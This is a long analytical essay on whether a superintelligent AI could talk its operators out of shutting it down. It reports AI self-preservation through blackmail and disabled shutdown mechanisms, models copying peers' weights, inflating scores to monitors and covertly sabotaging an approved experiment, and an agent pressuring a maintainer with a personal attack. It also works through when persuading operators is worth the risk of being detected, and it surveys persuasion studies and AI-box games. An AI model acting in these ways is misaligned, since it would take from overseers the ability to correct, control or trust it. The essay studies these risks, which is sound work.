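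Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know. If the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never needs to defer. An operator facing a superintelligence is probably closer to the second case. Between these extremes, the results are erratic, and telling the human more can make the assistant ask less often. In one variant of the file example, the human learns the full version number instead of just its first digit. The best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now asks about only one of the two kinds of code.

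Letting the human and the assistant communicate does not guarantee that the assistant will defer. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers, but if the human can tell the assistant everything, there is an optimal plan in which it never does. When the assistant can say only a limited amount, letting it say more sometimes makes it defer less often. This limited case seems the realistic one for a superintelligence, which could hardly convey all it knows in a form an operator could understand.

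Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's choice to ask. Such a person can do worse with more information, so an assistant that controls what they see could have an incentive to show them less. A well-meaning system might therefore limit what its operator knows for the operator's own good. Garber and colleagues leave open the question of how often this happens outside constructed examples. They also note that the payoff in such a model may leave out things people care about, including control itself.

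In these games, the assistant has no motive to lie because both sides want the same outcome. A misaligned system would have a motive to lie, and it could also mislead an operator with true information, as in the example of the biased safety test.

### Why words might be preferable to force

In Saklakov's model, an attempt to remove the switch always works. If failure meant certain shutdown, the patient system would gain from trying only if its chance of success was above about 51% (50.25 / 99), even if trying had no other downside. That would be hard to achieve with anything as conspicuous as seizing a data center.

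A failed attempt at persuasion often has no consequences. A system that advises people all day constantly gives reasons and raises doubts, so an operator who hears a weak case for postponing a shutdown will probably just disagree. Suppose that a failed attempt changes nothing unless somebody recognizes it as a deliberate attempt to influence them and therefore switches the system off. With the same numbers as before, an attempt is then worthwhile for the system roughly whenever it is more likely to succeed than to be detected. A 5% chance of success would justify a 2% chance of detection, and the system could try again after an undetected failure.

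People also remain able to act in the physical world. Operators who find that a system has disabled its off switch can still pull cables or call the power company. If they instead believe the system is safe, they will keep it supplied with electricity and spare parts, and may defend it to their colleagues. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that even an AI limited to text messages could convince a person to change the computers it runs on. This advantage of persuasion would shrink if robots did most of the physical work.

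Conitzer adds that any plan to have an AI defer to people needs people who can judge when it should stop and who will act on that judgement. An AI that influenced these people could undermine their judgement or their willingness to act. Conitzer proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work, which would reverse the usual incentive to avoid shutdown. But Thornley's theorem implies that such a system would try to get the shutdown button pressed, and Conitzer worries that it might do damage in the process.

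An attempt to influence operators could itself trigger a shutdown, and Saklakov's analysis partly supports this objection. If both sides know that the system would lose nothing by taking control, no peaceful arrangement is stable, and a rational human will shut it down first. An operator who catches a system trying to influence them learns something important about its goals. The risk of detection also grows with the number of attempts. If each conversation carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk, 10,000 conversations would almost certainly produce at least one detection. A careful system would therefore have reason to approach few people, or to say only things that nobody would count as an attempt at influence.

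The objection seems right about crude attempts. It is weaker where the influence looks like ordinary work, and it assumes that the person who notices can get others to treat the incident as grounds for shutdown. But it shows that premise 1 cannot mean that a superintelligence would manipulate people at every opportunity. A system that expects no shutdown soon may influence its operators best by doing its job well.

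### Blackmail in simulated companies

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported what 16 models did when given control of a fictional company's email. In the main version of the test, the model had instructions to promote American interests. The emails then revealed that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive would replace the model that day with one with opposite goals, and that the executive was having an affair.

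Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 runs each. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, 79% for DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick never resorted to blackmail with this exact prompt. No model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, but it is still an attempt to stay in operation by changing a person's decision. In an earlier demonstration, a Claude model noted in its reasoning that a threat "might backfire and leaves evidence", and then sent a veiled one. So the risk of detection affected how it worded the threat more than whether it sent one.

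Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models no acceptable way out. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the rest of the board could not be reached. Anthropic says the models preferred ethical means when they had any. The high rates therefore show what these models would do as a last resort, but are only weak evidence of how often they would choose manipulation over an honest appeal.

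According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier results showing AI models scheming for self-preservation came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Such scheming dropped to almost nothing without this language, which companies almost never use.

Thorstad describes a similar pattern in a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When another DeepMind team told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance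 probably came from confusion about which instruction had priority.

Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail also involves role-play. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI character had a different name. However, Anthropic had found in 2025 that Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was merely playing along with a test. Even a system that is role-playing can do real harm if it has a working email account.

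Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can reduce misbehavior there without reducing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognized the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations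 of being in an evaluation.

Lynch and colleagues then looked for other failures in newer models. In one scenario, a model working for an AI company objected to an experiment that the company had already approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that canceling the job openly would alert the team, who would restart it. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, though most sometimes interfered openly.

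Another of their cases comes closer to premise 1. Claude Opus 4.5, in a simulated job at Anthropic, believed that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then turned to a hesitant junior employee, gave her evidence, kept reminding her of the stakes, and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. It also told her repeatedly that she did not have to do anything. The concern was legitimate and the model was not trying to save itself, but it started working through a person once it could no longer act directly. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable automated way to detect this pattern, because each step looks reasonable on its own.

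These cases come from a deliberate search for failures, with details tailored to particular models, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

### Models that protect other models

The blackmail scenarios gave models a goal to defend. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California, tested whether models that weren't given such a goal would resist another model's shutdown. Each of eight models had to grade another AI's work or manage the server that stored the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Doing the task faithfully would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent this, and it was only told how well the two had worked together in the past.

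All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly, refusing the task as unethical, asking for an appeals process, and sometimes trying to persuade the user not to go ahead.

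Several models inflated the other AI's scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. If people rely on AI monitors to decide when to shut a system down, a false report can prevent that decision without anyone tampering with the shutdown mechanism. Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without. In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a larger effect for Gemini 3 Flash, from 2% to 83%.

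Song told Kahn that the prompts contained no language stressing the goal, so DeepMind's criticism does not apply directly. The models may still have been role-playing, or safety training may have given them an exaggerated idea of harm. *Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the study with five of the models and 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different numbers when they ran it again. In the replication, models protected a human employee from being fired about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to harm colleagues is more likely, and it could still keep a dangerous system running.

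Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of deceptive, covert or unintended behavior in 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that groups of agents can take serious unauthorized action outside a staged dilemma, though mainly by hacking. Lynch and colleagues recount a smaller incident that is closer to what premise 1 describes. After a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

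## How persuasive AI systems are and how far they could go

A system with a reason to influence its operators may still be bad at it. Premise 2 holds that a superintelligence could influence the relevant people well enough to avoid shutdown. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but researchers have measured how well existing systems persuade ordinary people, and people disagree about how much more persuasive AI could become.

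Linch sorts persuaders into four rough tiers. The lowest is the median person, and the second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson selling. The third is the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. The fourth is a superhuman persuader, which would be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. It would not have to hypnotize anyone or make irresistible arguments.

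In October 2026, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, placed AI persuasion, broadly understood, between the median person and the median professional. In December, Linch kept that estimate for the real world but placed AI between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings. The change came mostly from separating out the laboratory evidence, which in October had counted for less than a general impression that AI was not persuading many people outside experiments. One sign of this is that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have adopted AI about as fast as other white-collar workers, and much more slowly than software engineers. Linch thinks most researchers on the subject would lean more on the laboratory results and place AI higher.

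### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The strongest laboratory results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Three were about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

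The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems still did better, moving people by about 14 points in the first two experiments, 6 more than the debaters, and later beating the canvassers by about the same margin.

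Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. As Clark, in *Import AI 462*, describes, 43 of the debaters returned to practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. This helped, but not enough. The experiment also included an AI that had to write at a debater's length and speed:

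| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached champion debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI slowed to human pace | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, so the AI's advantage probably came from how much it could write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

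This would help a superintelligence less than it seems to, because people can read only so fast. A system that already writes more than a person can check gains little from writing more, and would presumably need some other advantage to become much more persuasive. Short anonymous text chats may also hide differences in human talent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders within a group differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, which suggests that the choice of persuader hardly matters in this setting. If Bill Clinton would do about as well as a good debater in such a chat, then an AI's win over the debaters is little evidence of how it compares with Clinton in person.

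In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their human conversation partners were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. Linch objects that donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence about larger ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the stakes were low. Signing a petition is also a low-stakes act. In a study of 14,779 British adults, one ten-minute conversation increased the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%, according to an AISI review cited in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026).

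The effects faded over the following months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

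Other studies also found that AI is persuasive in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive. But participants in all of these experiments were paid for their attention.

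### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views when it has to wait for the subject to come up. They built an AI assistant and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, but at most once per conversation.

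Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, that would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

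In the covert group, 40% of users never saw the assistant mention basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the policy because it connects to so many everyday subjects, and after five disappointing weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among users who did see it mentioned, the sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

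Timing probably also explains some of the gap. The open conversation took place minutes before the final survey, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old. About a quarter of the respondents had given the assistant an opening within the last day. Among them, the estimated effect of actually receiving the message was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This evidence is only suggestive, because these respondents were not a random group, but it fits how quickly the effects faded in the British experiments.

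A smaller test within the study seems more relevant to shutdown. During the third week, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to be positive about social media. This shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion worked considerably better when people were already talking about the subject, as an operator would be when asking a system about its own safety.

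Users of the covertly persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect a covert persuasion campaign by auditing the chatbot's answers, because the persuasion has to show up in them. This seems right for a campaign aimed at millions of people, but a system that only had to influence thirty key holders would leave far less to audit.

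### Persuasion without much understanding

Research ethics also limit what these experiments can measure. In 2025, researchers from Zurich secretly ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They did not get the users' consent, and they scrapped the study after a backlash. According to Linch, anonymous accounts run by GPT-4o were better at changing people's minds than about 98% of real users. Some used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counselor.

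In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters compared the same model's arguments with those of Reddit users and placed them at about the 78th percentile. The difference cannot be attributed to the lies, because rating an argument is not the same as being persuaded by it, and people who post on that forum have asked for counterarguments. But Linch's main conclusion seems sound. An AI trying to take power would not follow research ethics either, so experiments that do may underestimate how persuasive it could be.

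People usually think that good persuaders need "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and want. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game. A player had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target knew only some of the facts. The player would win by revealing two particular missing facts, but lose by revealing everything. The player could see what the target knew and valued in the easier version, but had to find out by asking in the harder one.

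Players first tried to persuade a simple program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing, and responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 won 65% of the easier games but only 6% of the harder ones, which is no better than chance. Human players won 22% of the easier games and 29% of the harder ones. Compared with the human players, o3 asked few questions and revealed a lot of information.

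Human volunteers then took the program's place, with instructions about what to value and a cash bonus for choosing correctly. o3 won 51% of the harder games, while human players won 34%. With only about 45 games on each side, that gap could be chance, but o3's improvement from 6% is unlikely to be. Moore and colleagues conclude that an AI can persuade people effectively through rhetoric, without planning around what is in their minds.

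The program's resistance may not mean that an operator who follows strict rules would resist a superintelligence, because o3 dates from early 2025 and a superintelligence would presumably be able to ask good questions. If it had already read the operator's email, it might not need to ask many.

### The case for a ceiling

A superintelligence is usually defined as better than the best humans at social tasks too, so there is little dispute that it would reach Linch's top tier. The disagreement is about how much a persuader in that tier could achieve, since people might be hard to persuade however skilled the persuader is.

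The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When these checks fail, people are more likely to reject something true than to accept something false. Mercier thinks this is why most propaganda and political campaigning achieves so little. Humans may also already be close to the limit of persuasive skill, though not of mathematical skill, because persuading others has mattered to their evolutionary success for a very long time.

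Some recent evidence does not fit this picture well. Participants in the British experiments could not tell which partners were making false claims. In the basic income study, people clearly recognized the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Being an AI may even help. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing view when they believed an AI had written the message. The checks Mercier describes presumably developed for dealing with other people, who cannot produce 300 words of plausible facts in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given their participants less chance to think of objections.

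Real-world results are the better argument for a ceiling. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and AI-generated advertisements are still advertisements, so I would conclude only that any effect was too small to stand out.

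One campaign used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Foreign influence operations have not done well either. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

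These failures are mostly failures to get attention. David Rand, who worked on several of the election experiments, makes the same point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), saying that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it and that getting them to engage is hard. Simon thinks getting attention is harder than being persuasive. Simon also cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because reaching people is expensive with either method.

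Another argument for a ceiling on persuasion is that changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting them to make a sacrifice or take a risk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which change attitudes most, have worked less well on political action. The acts in these experiments cost less than a pound or took a few seconds, and none of the experiments got anyone to risk a job or a friendship.

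### The case against a ceiling

Most of the experiments involve strangers who talk for 15 minutes. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggested that AI systems would become more persuasive as they formed lasting relationships with their users, but the evidence is still thin. In the basic income study, users' trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the first month. The covert effect was nearly three times as large among people who trusted it (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people have made drastic decisions after months of intense conversation with a chatbot, in episodes often called "AI psychosis". These episodes suggest that a chatbot can lead someone to act at great personal sacrifice, although the people involved were probably more vulnerable than average, and nobody had picked them out in advance.

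*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI's influence comes from its record as an adviser and doesn't require a salesman's skill with words. If an AI is nearly always right, it is in people's interest to trust it, and the difficulty is noticing the rare occasion when they shouldn't. A commenter asks what catastrophic belief an AI could instill that human advisers would not, and expects developers to restrict what their systems say about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. This is a fair challenge for today's products, but it is less reassuring about a system that its developers no longer control.

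Tailoring messages to the individual has been a popular worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but it has had little effect in experiments so far. Simon reports that in a study of more than 42,000 people, packing messages with facts helped much more than adapting them to a person's attitudes and demographics. The game with o3 suggests an exception. Knowing the target's mind made no significant difference against human volunteers, but it raised o3's success from 6% to 65% against the program that responded only to relevant facts. Tailoring may therefore matter most against careful people, a group that hopefully includes key holders.

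There is almost no evidence about how persuasive many coordinated conversations would be. A superintelligence could talk to an operator, the operator's deputy and an outside expert on the same day, and keep the three conversations consistent. Many participants in the British experiments had several conversations, but within each experiment these were about different policies, and the researchers did not also try to persuade the participants' friends or colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. The weekly surveys in the basic income study showed no growing effect, but the doses were so small that this is weak evidence about what a determined effort could do.

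### Whether slightly superhuman is enough

Some participants in the online debate about AI risk argue that the upper limit on AI persuasiveness hardly matters. Lenin and Napoleon gained control of large countries with ordinary human abilities. An AI slightly better than they were, and able to help many ambitious people at once, could presumably do something similar without any new form of influence. It might not even need to be a mastermind if it were likeable enough to bring together talented people who would otherwise never have cooperated.

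Skeptics reply that such careers depended heavily on luck. Far more people with similar ambitions failed, and most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, so it is hard to separate their skill from their circumstances. Rivals also notice someone who is gaining power and organize against them, whereas a computer program does not organize against a hacker.

An AI could depend less on luck by trying many times. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would give a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because one exposed attempt would put people on guard against the rest, so the calculation works best for attempts that nobody recognizes.

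The argument seems stronger for avoiding a shutdown than for taking over a country. A dictator has to get thousands of people to do dangerous things, but a system trying to avoid shutdown may only need to make a few people hesitate. It could conceivably do that with the abilities of a good human professional. But a would-be dictator can choose when to act and whom to recruit, while the system has to persuade whoever is able to shut it down, possibly after they have seen alarming evidence.

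Tadepalli quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. The order matters less here than elsewhere because it doesn't affect premise 2, which concerns a system that is already superhuman both at persuasion and in general.

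### From policy opinions to an off switch

None of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether to stop an AI, and some of their results apply to that decision better than others. The problem of getting people's attention mostly does not apply. Unlike voters, who can ignore a text message, people who run an AI system have to read its reports and will probably ask it questions when something looks wrong. For them, the experiment with open conversation is a better guide than the eight-week covert one.

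The fading of persuasive effects over months doesn't help much either. Under OpenAI's procedure, responders have 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false, so an effect that lasts an afternoon would be long enough. The difficulty of persuading people to make sacrifices helps more, but only if the rules make the system stop by default, so that it has to get somebody to intervene on its behalf and take responsibility for that. If a shutdown instead requires somebody to act, the system benefits from inaction, which requires no sacrifice from the key holder at the time.

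AI systems may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to do one or the other with people's existing views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but never more confident. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on an election study, similarly reports that chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilizing supporters, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. If this holds for shutdown decisions, a system could more easily make key holders doubt that it must stop than turn them into committed defenders.

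Other differences favor the operators. They know more about AI than the average survey participant knows about basic income, and they have far more at stake. Velez and colleagues expect persuasion to have smaller effects on topics where people already hold firm opinions. Operators also have colleagues who can argue back, which no participant in these experiments had.

Even a large average effect changes only the decisions that were close. Suppose ten key holders rate the case for a shutdown at 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 100, and each will act if their rating is above 50. A conversation that lowers every rating by 13 points, roughly the immediate effect in the British experiments, brings only the two most hesitant people below 50. The shutdown still happens if it requires eight or fewer people to act, but fails if it requires more. If one of the ten held the only key, the shutdown would fail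 only if that person was one of the two most hesitant.

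## One person in charge of the switch

The simplest shutdown procedure leaves the decision to one person, like the man Hinton imagined in charge of unplugging the AI. Writers on AI risk call this person a gatekeeper, a term from an older debate about whether people could safely keep a powerful AI in a "box", a sealed computer with only a text channel to the outside, and let one person decide whether to release it. The AI probably has an easier task when the gatekeeper holds an off switch, because that person usually has to act to stop it, while someone guarding a box only has to keep refusing to let it out.

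### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was arguing with people who thought a superintelligence could be contained in a box. He believed that it could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". They replied that they could always refuse to let it out, and that they couldn't imagine anything it might say to change their minds. So he proposed a test in which he would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. They would chat online for at least two hours, and he would pay $10 if he was still in the box at the end.

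He wrote down full rules after the second game. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up, but can otherwise resist by any means, including being illogical or dropping out of character.

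Some rules help the AI. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and the cure is real within the game. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The gatekeeper also has sole authority over the release and cannot consult friends or a committee.

Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read a successful argument and say it would never have worked on them. They can't be so sure they would have resisted if they don't know how the gatekeeper was persuaded.

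The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, both let him out, giving up $10 and $20. People later began offering thousands of dollars for a game, and he played three more. He won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

The AI player therefore won three of the five games. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said that he had intended from the start to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about the methods. He doubted that the AI player could beat anyone with a real outside reason to win. If his account is right, the AI player won all three games in which the gatekeeper had little to lose, and lost the other two. This is only weak evidence that the stakes mattered, because if they made no difference, the two losses would still have fallen on those two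 games one time in ten.

### Games won and lost by other players

Other people took up the game, mostly on the internet forum LessWrong. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by Tuxedage, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who gave in, had wanted to play because they couldn't think of any argument that might work. Asked afterwards whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic said no, and described a phase of wanting to let the AI out that "lasted quite a while". A phase like that could be enough to make the person in charge of the switch miss a shutdown deadline.

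Tuxedage's follow-up, *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, describes two more games against the two highest bidders, who paid $300 each to play as gatekeepers. Tuxedage lost both. Alexei had put the AI's chance of winning at 2%, and the other gatekeeper had put it below 1%, but both came away thinking they had nearly lost. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable one is. The other gatekeeper credited the win partly to having read Tuxedage's earlier posts, which gave away the general approach.

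Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses, but this seems to include games played as gatekeeper. As the AI, Tuxedage appears to have won one game out of four. Tuxedage wondered whether the earlier win had been luck, and whether gatekeepers who had paid so much to play were talking themselves into being impressed.

Nearly all of these conversations are secret, but pinkgothic published the log of the game described in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), with the gatekeeper's consent. The gatekeeper had put the AI's chance of winning at 0% and planned to run down the clock by keeping the AI busy with questions. This worked for about two hours, until he was drawn into debating whether the AI should be free. Playing the AI, pinkgothic argued that it was cruel to confine a thinking being with almost no contact with the world. He released the AI after 2 hours and 32 minutes.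 The players had agreed that the AI would lose at two and a half hours, but he hadn't checked the clock.

A third person reviewed the log and accepted the result as a win. Her main reservation was that the players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, which may have made the gatekeeper more trusting. Pinkgothic had expected to lose, and thinks the same kind of argument would work on many people but not everyone.

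Gatekeepers who lose can be just as surprised. Datawitch, who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, could not imagine losing to someone of roughly equal ability. The game lasted about four hours and felt like "a social marathon". The AI player was a housemate who knew Datawitch well, and no money was at stake. The defeat led Datawitch to expect no chance against a superintelligence, which might have read years of private messages and could keep talking for an eight-hour shift every day.

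Sometimes the AI player's plan fails. In *Gatekeeper Victory*, Double relied on a threat of unpleasantness that Double thought no human could resist. The gatekeeper acknowledged the threat and carried on, and Double eventually gave up. Double explained that the plan would have worked on Double, and that other minds differ more than one tends to assume.

In another game, the gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy. Each of the AI's proposals needed someone else's approval or turned out to be illegal, and time ran out after 2 hours and 20 minutes. By then, the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had released nanobots the AI designed into the atmosphere. Under the rules, the gatekeeper still won because nobody formally let the AI out. Real operators could make the same mistake if they guarded against releasing an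 AI but paid less attention to its other requests.

### What the games are worth as evidence

The AI got out in six of the 13 games described here. That rate is almost no guide to how often it would happen in general, because people tend to write up surprising results. One reader of Datawitch's account mentioned winning as gatekeeper and never reporting it because the outcome was so predictable. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that only two people were known to have won as the AI, out of a great many games.

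The players were also self-selected. In 2002, Yudkowsky had a policy of playing only against people who recommended keeping an AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. Such people may be unusually overconfident. He did not follow this policy in his three later games, where he thought the gatekeepers were merely curious. Many players in the other games were fascinated by AI risk, and some may have been willing to lose to draw attention to the danger. Two skeptics who read Datawitch's account offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get them to release the AI.

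Such explanations are hard to rule out because the conversations are secret. Independent readers have confirmed that a few of the conversations followed the rules, but outsiders still cannot judge whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real AI. One reader suggested letting a trusted person check each log and report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. This would have kept the arguments secret while answering the most obvious doubts. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

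The most serious weakness seems to be that letting the AI out has no real consequences. Every gatekeeper knew that the "AI" was a person at a keyboard and that nobody would be harmed. A real gatekeeper would have far stronger reasons to refuse. But they would also have stronger reasons to agree, since a real AI might actually have the cure for cancer that is only imaginary in the game.

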